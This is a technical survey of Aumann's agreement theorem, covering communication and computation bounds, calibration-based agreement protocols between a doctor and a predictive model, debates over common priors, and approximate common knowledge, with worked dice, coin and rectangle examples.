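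Averaging f over a sample fails when a message depends on an exact threshold, as "high" and "medium" do. If the true average is extremely close to the threshold, a perfect Bayesian would know which side it is on, but no sample of reasonable size can show this. Aaronson therefore has everyone, perfect Bayesians included, add a small random number to each announced estimate. A slight error in the estimate then only slightly changes the probability of each possible message, so the referee can hardly detect it. With this noise, 2/(δε²) messages are still enough.

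The listener also has to estimate how likely the speaker was to send a given message in each state, which depends on how the speaker interpreted earlier messages. To do this, each person builds a *sampling tree* before the conversation starts. Person 1 draws states that fit their own information. For each of these, person 1 draws states that person 2 would consider possible there, then for each of those, states that person 1 would consider possible, and so on, with one level for every message to come. When a message arrives, person 1 uses the lower branches to estimate what person 2 would have said in each sampled state, and gives more weight in the new average to states in which the message would have been likely.

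The depth of these trees is the number of messages, R, and the number of branches at each point grows exponentially with R², so the total size is exponential in R³, or in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For the very loose standard of ε = δ = 1/2, Aaronson's figure is more than 2^36,864, a number with over 11,000 digits, where each step is drawing a state or calculating f.

The total does not depend on n, and Aaronson takes this as strong evidence that computing time is not a fundamental barrier to agreement. He expects that better methods could shrink the exponent, perhaps to 1/(δε²), and points out that real people may be able to sample states given what they have just heard, which his procedure does not assume. Still, the result is far weaker than the one about messages, because people could exchange sixty-four messages but no physical computer could build the trees.

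### Calibration in place of Bayesian reasoning

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, avoid the trees by requiring less of the participants. Their main example is a doctor and a predictive model that have different information about the same patients. For each patient, the two take turns giving a prediction until their predictions are within ε of each other, and both later receive the outcome.

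The doctor and the model don't need priors, but both must satisfy a condition called *conversation calibration*. Among all the cases in which the doctor said 40 percent at a given round and the model then answered 70 percent, the outcome must have occurred 70 percent of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every round, and the doctor's answers must meet the same standard. Anyone with the records can check this. Perfect Bayesians with a correct prior satisfy the condition automatically.

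If both participants are calibrated in this way, their predictions over a long enough series of cases come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This limit is the same as Aaronson's, and the proof resembles his. When a calibrated answer differs from the previous prediction by more than ε, it lowers the average squared error on those cases by at least about ε². A round that ends in disagreement on a fraction δ of all cases therefore lowers the overall average by about δε². The error cannot fall below zero, so the number of such rounds is limited. The final predictions are more accurate on average than either participant's first ones, and longer conversations bring larger gains.

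By the same approach, the limit is d/(ε²δ) rounds when the participants predict d numbers at once. If each instead names only the action they think best, such as a treatment, and they stop when each considers the other's choice within ε of the best, the limit is 1/(εδ) rounds, however many numbers the choice depends on. With ε = δ = 1/4, that is 16 rounds.

Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to make any existing model approximately calibrated, whoever it talks to. The method needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, which for ε = δ = 1/4 is about 260,000 times a constant. It doesn't calibrate the doctor, who has to be calibrated too. Calibration is much easier to believe of a doctor than perfect Bayesian reasoning, and the records could disprove it, but it is still an assumption about how people respond to advice.

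### Quick agreement and poor decisions

In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Mark Bedaywi and three colleagues at Berkeley measure how poor accuracy can still be even when it improves. Their participants have a common prior and goal, and in each round they announce the action that looks best to them.

In one example, two people each receive a random digit from 0 to 9 and have to name the last digit of the sum. A correct answer earns a reward, which is slightly larger when the answer is 0. Whatever digit a person holds, all ten answers are equally likely, so both say "0" at once and neither ever has a reason to change. They are right one time in ten, although they could always be right if they told each other their digits. In the fair dice example of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, people also agree without learning what the other knows,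 but here that reduces their chance of earning the reward. In general, if c bits of well-chosen communication would allow a perfect decision, lasting agreement guarantees only about 2 to the power of −c/2 of the possible reward.

Lasting agreement can also take a very long time to reach. Suppose two people each hold a number from 1 to 100. The numbers are either equal or adjacent, and each person has to say whether the numbers are equal. Any given equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as any given adjacent pair. For someone who holds 1, the only adjacent number is 2, so the probability that the numbers are equal is 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent. For someone who holds 50, both 49 and 51 are adjacent, so the probability is 1.5/3.5, or about 43 percent.

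If both hold 50, both say "different" in the first round. This rules out 1 and 100, since anyone holding those would have said "equal". The second round rules out 2 and 99 in the same way. They give this wrong answer for 49 rounds in all, until only 50 and 51 are left. Then both switch to "equal", though they are only 60 percent sure. They could have found the right answer with two bits, by each saying whether their number was odd or even.

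This does not contradict Aaronson's theorem, since the two agreed in the first round. But if they had stopped once they agreed, they would have settled on the wrong answer. The Berkeley group therefore looks for protocols that lead to good decisions, without aiming at agreement. If some exchange of c bits leads to good decisions, their algorithm finds, in polynomial time, one that does nearly as well. That exchange may be exponentially longer than c, but its length does not depend on how many different things each person might have observed.

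## Which assumptions the theorem needs, and why people still disagree

Scientists who have argued for decades usually know one another's opinions, and know that the others know theirs, yet many still disagree. If they are as rational as people can be, at least one of the theorem's other assumptions must fail for them.

### The common prior

The theorem fails without a common prior. Suppose two people have no private information about tomorrow's weather, and one starts with a 30 percent probability of rain and the other with 60 percent. Once they tell each other, both probabilities are common knowledge, but neither person has learned anything that would change their own.

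The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily" about probabilities, but he did not think the evidence conclusive. Someone can respect a colleague's acumen and still suspect a systematic bias of the kind the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Tversky also suggested to him that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit what they already think. So two people with the same prior could disagree because each doubts how the other has used it.

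In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, the economist Gul (1998) questioned whether the common prior assumption means anything. He was responding to a 1987 paper in which Aumann used the same model to argue that Bayesian players must end up in an equilibrium. Gul argued that people actually have present beliefs about the world, about one another's beliefs, and so on. If the states and the prior are only a way of writing these beliefs down, there was never a stage before people learned anything, so it makes no sense to ask what priors they held then. If there was such a stage, Gul considers the model "distinctively non-Bayesian" and still finds the assumption that everyone shared a prior problematic.

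Aumann replied in the same year. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Lederman quotes a sentence from the reply that restates Harsanyi's view that differences in probabilities should reflect only differences in information. Lederman also describes later work, by Yossi Feinberg and others, that defines a common prior as a kind of consistency among present beliefs, without an earlier stage. One sign of this consistency is that no outsider can make a sure profit by betting with the group. The two people with different forecasts fail this test. If a ticket pays a dollar when it rains, an outsider can buy it from the first person for 40 cents, sell it to the second for 50, and keep ten cents whatever the weather. This definition answers the complaint that the assumption has no meaning, but it gives little reason to believe the assumption, because each of the two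 has made a good bet according to their own forecast.

Robin Hanson defends the stronger position stated in the title of his paper *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. He and the economist Tyler Cowen have argued that people cannot easily justify favoring their own priors. If temperament or upbringing produced the 30 and the 60 percent, each person might as easily have ended up with the other's number, and needs some reason to think their own background led to the better estimate. They may have one, such as better teachers, but that is a claim about the world, which the other person can examine and dispute. The argument challenges the view that priors are a matter of taste, though it does not determine which prior the two should adopt.

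### What different priors cost

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the final version of the 2025 paper, studies how long agreement takes without a common prior. The participants are N humans and AI systems who have to agree on M objectives, such as helpfulness or privacy. Each participant has their own priors, and up to D states bear on each objective. Nayebi's upper limit on the number of messages is of order

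MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For two participants and one objective, this is D + 1/(ε²δ²), ignoring constant factors. Aaronson's limit of 1/(δε²), which assumes a common prior, does not depend on D. If a state consists of thirty yes-or-no facts, D is over a billion. In a talk in June 2026, Nayebi noted that D is usually exponentially large in practice.

The term with D comes from a first stage, where the participants exchange estimates until some common prior could account for all their posteriors. They then adopt that prior and continue much as Aaronson's participants do. Nayebi reasons that as long as they disagree in the first stage, somebody's partition becomes finer about every N messages. Each of the N partitions can become finer at most D − 1 times, so this stage takes on the order of N²D messages.

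This reasoning seems to require that people have enough private information to reveal. The two people with different forecasts could repeat 30 and 60 percent forever without either ruling out a single state, and no common prior would account for both numbers.

The analysis also does not prove that agreement must be slow when D is large, because Nayebi's lower bound for all protocols, of order MN² log(1/ε) bits, does not include D. A second lower bound does grow with D. It is of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the priors are, but it holds only for protocols in which people first construct a common prior and no single bit changes the likelihoods by more than a constant factor. Both bounds grow with the number of objectives, and Nayebi concludes that developers should align AI systems to a small set of values on which people can agree.

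### Known partitions

Aumann defended the assumption of known partitions by arguing that a complete state already includes who learns what. Wei Dai, in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, objects that real people cannot make the inferences this requires. The listener has to know everything the speaker might have learned, and the speaker has to know that the listener knows this, or the speaker will misread the reply. Dai thinks a single error can make the whole process fail.

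Aumann's coin of unknown bias can illustrate such an error. Person 1 tosses it four times and sees three heads, while person 2 tosses it once and sees a tail. They announce 2/3 and 1/3. Person 2 is wrongly certain that person 1 also tossed once, so infers a single head and moves to 1/2. Person 1 knows that person 2 tossed once, infers the tail and announces 4/7. This number is impossible under person 2's belief that person 1 tossed only once, and conditioning on an impossible event is undefined.

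In Aumann's framework, person 2 would have given some probability to four tosses from the start. But then the two people need the same prior about both the coin and every way either of them could have obtained information. This defense keeps the theorem general by making the common prior a much stronger assumption.

Dai advises people to share their evidence, after which agreement is obvious and needs no theorem. When a reader pointed to Aaronson's proof that a short exchange is enough, Dai answered that the computation would still be impractical for people, most of whom cannot multiply three-digit numbers in their heads. Another reader argued that people who cannot finish the calculation should admit they have no good grounds for preferring their own opinion. Dai found this sensible but thought people might not know to do it. He attributed disagreements between people trying to be rational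 to different priors, different computational shortcuts or errors, and an incomplete exchange of information.

### Four hidden assumptions

The economist Stephen Morris described an argument in 1995 that turns the theorem against the common prior. If people had common priors, they could never disagree publicly, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. Lederman replies that the argument is invalid, because Aumann's proof also requires four things to be common knowledge:

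- which prior is the common one;
- that everyone updates by conditioning that prior on their information;
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it;
- that everyone updates only on what is true.

In Aumann's model these conditions hold in every state, so they are common knowledge. The usual argument for a common prior implies only that rational people have the same prior, not that they all know which one it is. Lederman therefore constructs examples in which all four conditions hold in the true state but fail in some other state that matters to what people know about each other.

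In one example, the six states are the rolls of a die. Person 1 learns whether the roll is 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, and person 2 learns whether it is low (1–3) or high (4–6). Each then states the probability that the roll is even. Person 1 always says 1/2. If person 2 always thought the die was fair, they would say 1/3 after a low roll and 2/3 after a high one. But suppose person 2 has a different prior after a high roll, in which a 5 is four times as likely as any other number. They would then say 1/3 after a high roll too. The posteriors 1/2 and 1/3 are the same in every state and therefore common knowledge. If the roll is a 1, both people have the fair-die prior, and they still disagree.

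Even if it is common knowledge that two people share a prior, they can still disagree if they do not know which prior it is. In Lederman's seven-state example, they have posteriors of 2/3 and 1/2. He thinks rational people could well be in this position, because the right prior might depend on physical laws that they do not know.

Doubts about updating have a similar effect. Both people now have the fair-die prior in every state. Person 1 learns whether the roll is low or high, and person 2 learns only whether it is 1–2 or 3–6. Each then states the probability that the roll is a 1 or a 6. Person 1 always says 1/3. Person 2 correctly says 1/2 after learning 1–2, but suppose they would also say 1/2 after learning 3–6, when the correct answer is 1/4. If the roll is a 1, neither person has made a mistake, but the possibility that person 2 could have made a mistake allows them to disagree.

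Lederman finds the case of false beliefs perhaps the most intuitive, since people very often think others may be mistaken. Suppose a coin landed heads and person 2 is certain that it did. Person 1 gives heads a probability of 90 percent, and thinks person 2 would be just as certain of heads if the coin had landed tails. Both can know all this about each other and still disagree.

In these examples with dice and a coin, Aumann's averaging argument still limits the gap. Let η be the prior probability of the states in which person 2 has another prior, miscalculates or is certain of something false. Person 1's posterior is an average of zeros and ones over all the states, and person 2's is the same average without the states where such a failure occurs. Leaving out states with a total probability of η can change the average by at most η. In the coin example, η and the gap are both 10 percent.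 In the two dice cases, η is 1/2 and 2/3, and the gap is 1/6 in both. Failures of this kind can therefore explain large public disagreements only among people who think such failures quite likely. Morris's argument no longer works as a proof, but it is still puzzling that people who trust each other's judgment should be far apart.

The remaining assumption, that people know what they know, can fail when perception is inexact. Suppose person 1 sees a rectangle from a distance and cannot detect differences of less than 0.6 centimeters in height or width. The rectangle is equally likely to be any of six sizes, in centimeters: 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10 and 11.5 × 11. The two people discuss the probability that it is neither 10.5 × 10.5 nor 11 × 10.5. Person 2, who cannot see the rectangle, says 2/3.

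Person 1 says 1/2 whichever rectangle it is, because half of the possibilities are always among the four. If it is 10 × 10, person 1 also cannot rule out 10.5 × 10.5. If it is 10.5 × 10.5, person 1 also cannot rule out 10 × 10, 10 × 11 or 11 × 10.5. The other cases work out the same way. These sets of possibilities overlap, so they do not form a partition, and averaging over them counts the two middle rectangles too often.

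When the rectangle is 10 × 10, person 1 knows that it is not 11 × 10.5. But person 1 does not know that they know this, because they would not know it if the rectangle were 10.5 × 10.5. Someone who could tell exactly which rectangles they had ruled out could work out which one they were looking at. Lederman adds two states to the example to show that person 1 need not actually lack this self-knowledge. As with the other assumptions, it is enough that person 2 cannot rule out that person 1 lacks it.

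### Nearly common knowledge

Common knowledge may also be only approximate, for instance when one person is not quite sure the other was listening. In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved that the theorem then holds approximately. As Pacuit and Yang explain, a person *p-believes* an event if they give it a probability of at least p. An event is *p-self-evident* if everyone p-believes it whenever it occurs. An event E is *common p-belief* in a state if that state belongs to a p-self-evident event throughout which everyone p-believes E. If two people with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors, the posteriors differ by at most 1 − p, so with p at 95 percent they can be at most five percentage points apart. Zvika Neeman later refined the bound to this form.

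In the marble example, the posteriors are 1/2 and 1/3 in boxes α, β and γ, but not in δ. When the marble is in α or β, person 1 is certain of this, while person 2 cannot rule out γ and gives {α, β} a probability of 2/3. So {α, β} is 2/3-self-evident, and the posteriors are common 2/3-belief at α. The theorem allows a gap of up to 1/3, and the actual gap is 1/6.

The proof is another averaging argument. Let A be the event they are discussing, let C be the event that the posteriors are common p-belief, and let Bᵢ be the union of the cells in which person i p-believes C. Person i has the same posterior, rᵢ, in all these cells, so rᵢ is the prior probability of A given Bᵢ. C lies inside Bᵢ and has prior probability at least p given Bᵢ. If x is the prior probability of A given C, then rᵢ is at least px and at most px + (1 − p). Both posteriors lie in this interval, so they differ by at most 1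 − p.

Pawlowitsch and colleagues measure the distance from common knowledge with two numbers, which are unrelated to those in (ε, δ)-agreement. An event E is *(δ, ε)-common knowledge* on an event B under two conditions. For each person, B must match some union of that person's cells, except for states whose total probability is at most δ times that of B. And E must occur throughout B, except on a share of at most ε. If the posteriors are (δ, ε)-common knowledge and 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, the posteriors differ by at most

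(2δ + ε)/(1 + δ).

For δ = ε = 0.05, this is 1/7. In the marble example, taking {α, β, γ} as B gives δ = 1/3 and ε = 0, so the bound is 1/2, weaker than the 1/3 from common p-belief. The newer theorem's advantage is that it also covers continuous probability spaces, where any exact posterior may have probability zero, while earlier results of this kind covered countable ones. It can therefore handle ranges of posteriors instead of exact values. For example, if it is fully common knowledge that one person's posterior is between 60 and 70 percent, it cannot also be common knowledge that the other's is between 20 and 30 percent.

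Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, prove exact agreement without a common prior, partitions or the requirement that cells have positive probability. They also replace knowledge with certainty, meaning a probability of 1. Each person has a set of probabilities for each thing they might learn, and the chain rule of probability connects these sets. If two people's posteriors are common certainty, they are equal under three further conditions:

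- Each person is certain of their own probabilities.
- Anything a person is certain of, given some information, is itself something they could learn.
- Given the smallest event around the true state that both could learn, the two have the same probabilities.

The condition on what people could learn excludes cases like this one. Alice and Bob both start out certain that the state is d, and both are wrong. Alice learns that the state is b or c and becomes certain that it is b, while Bob learns that it is a, b or c and becomes certain that it is c. Their disagreement about b can be common certainty, because each is certain of more than they have learned.

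The condition of equal probabilities replaces the common prior, and people can still differ about everything else. The two people with different forecasts for rain do not meet this condition. They have no private information, so the smallest event that both could learn is the set of all states, and they already assign different probabilities to rain given that event.
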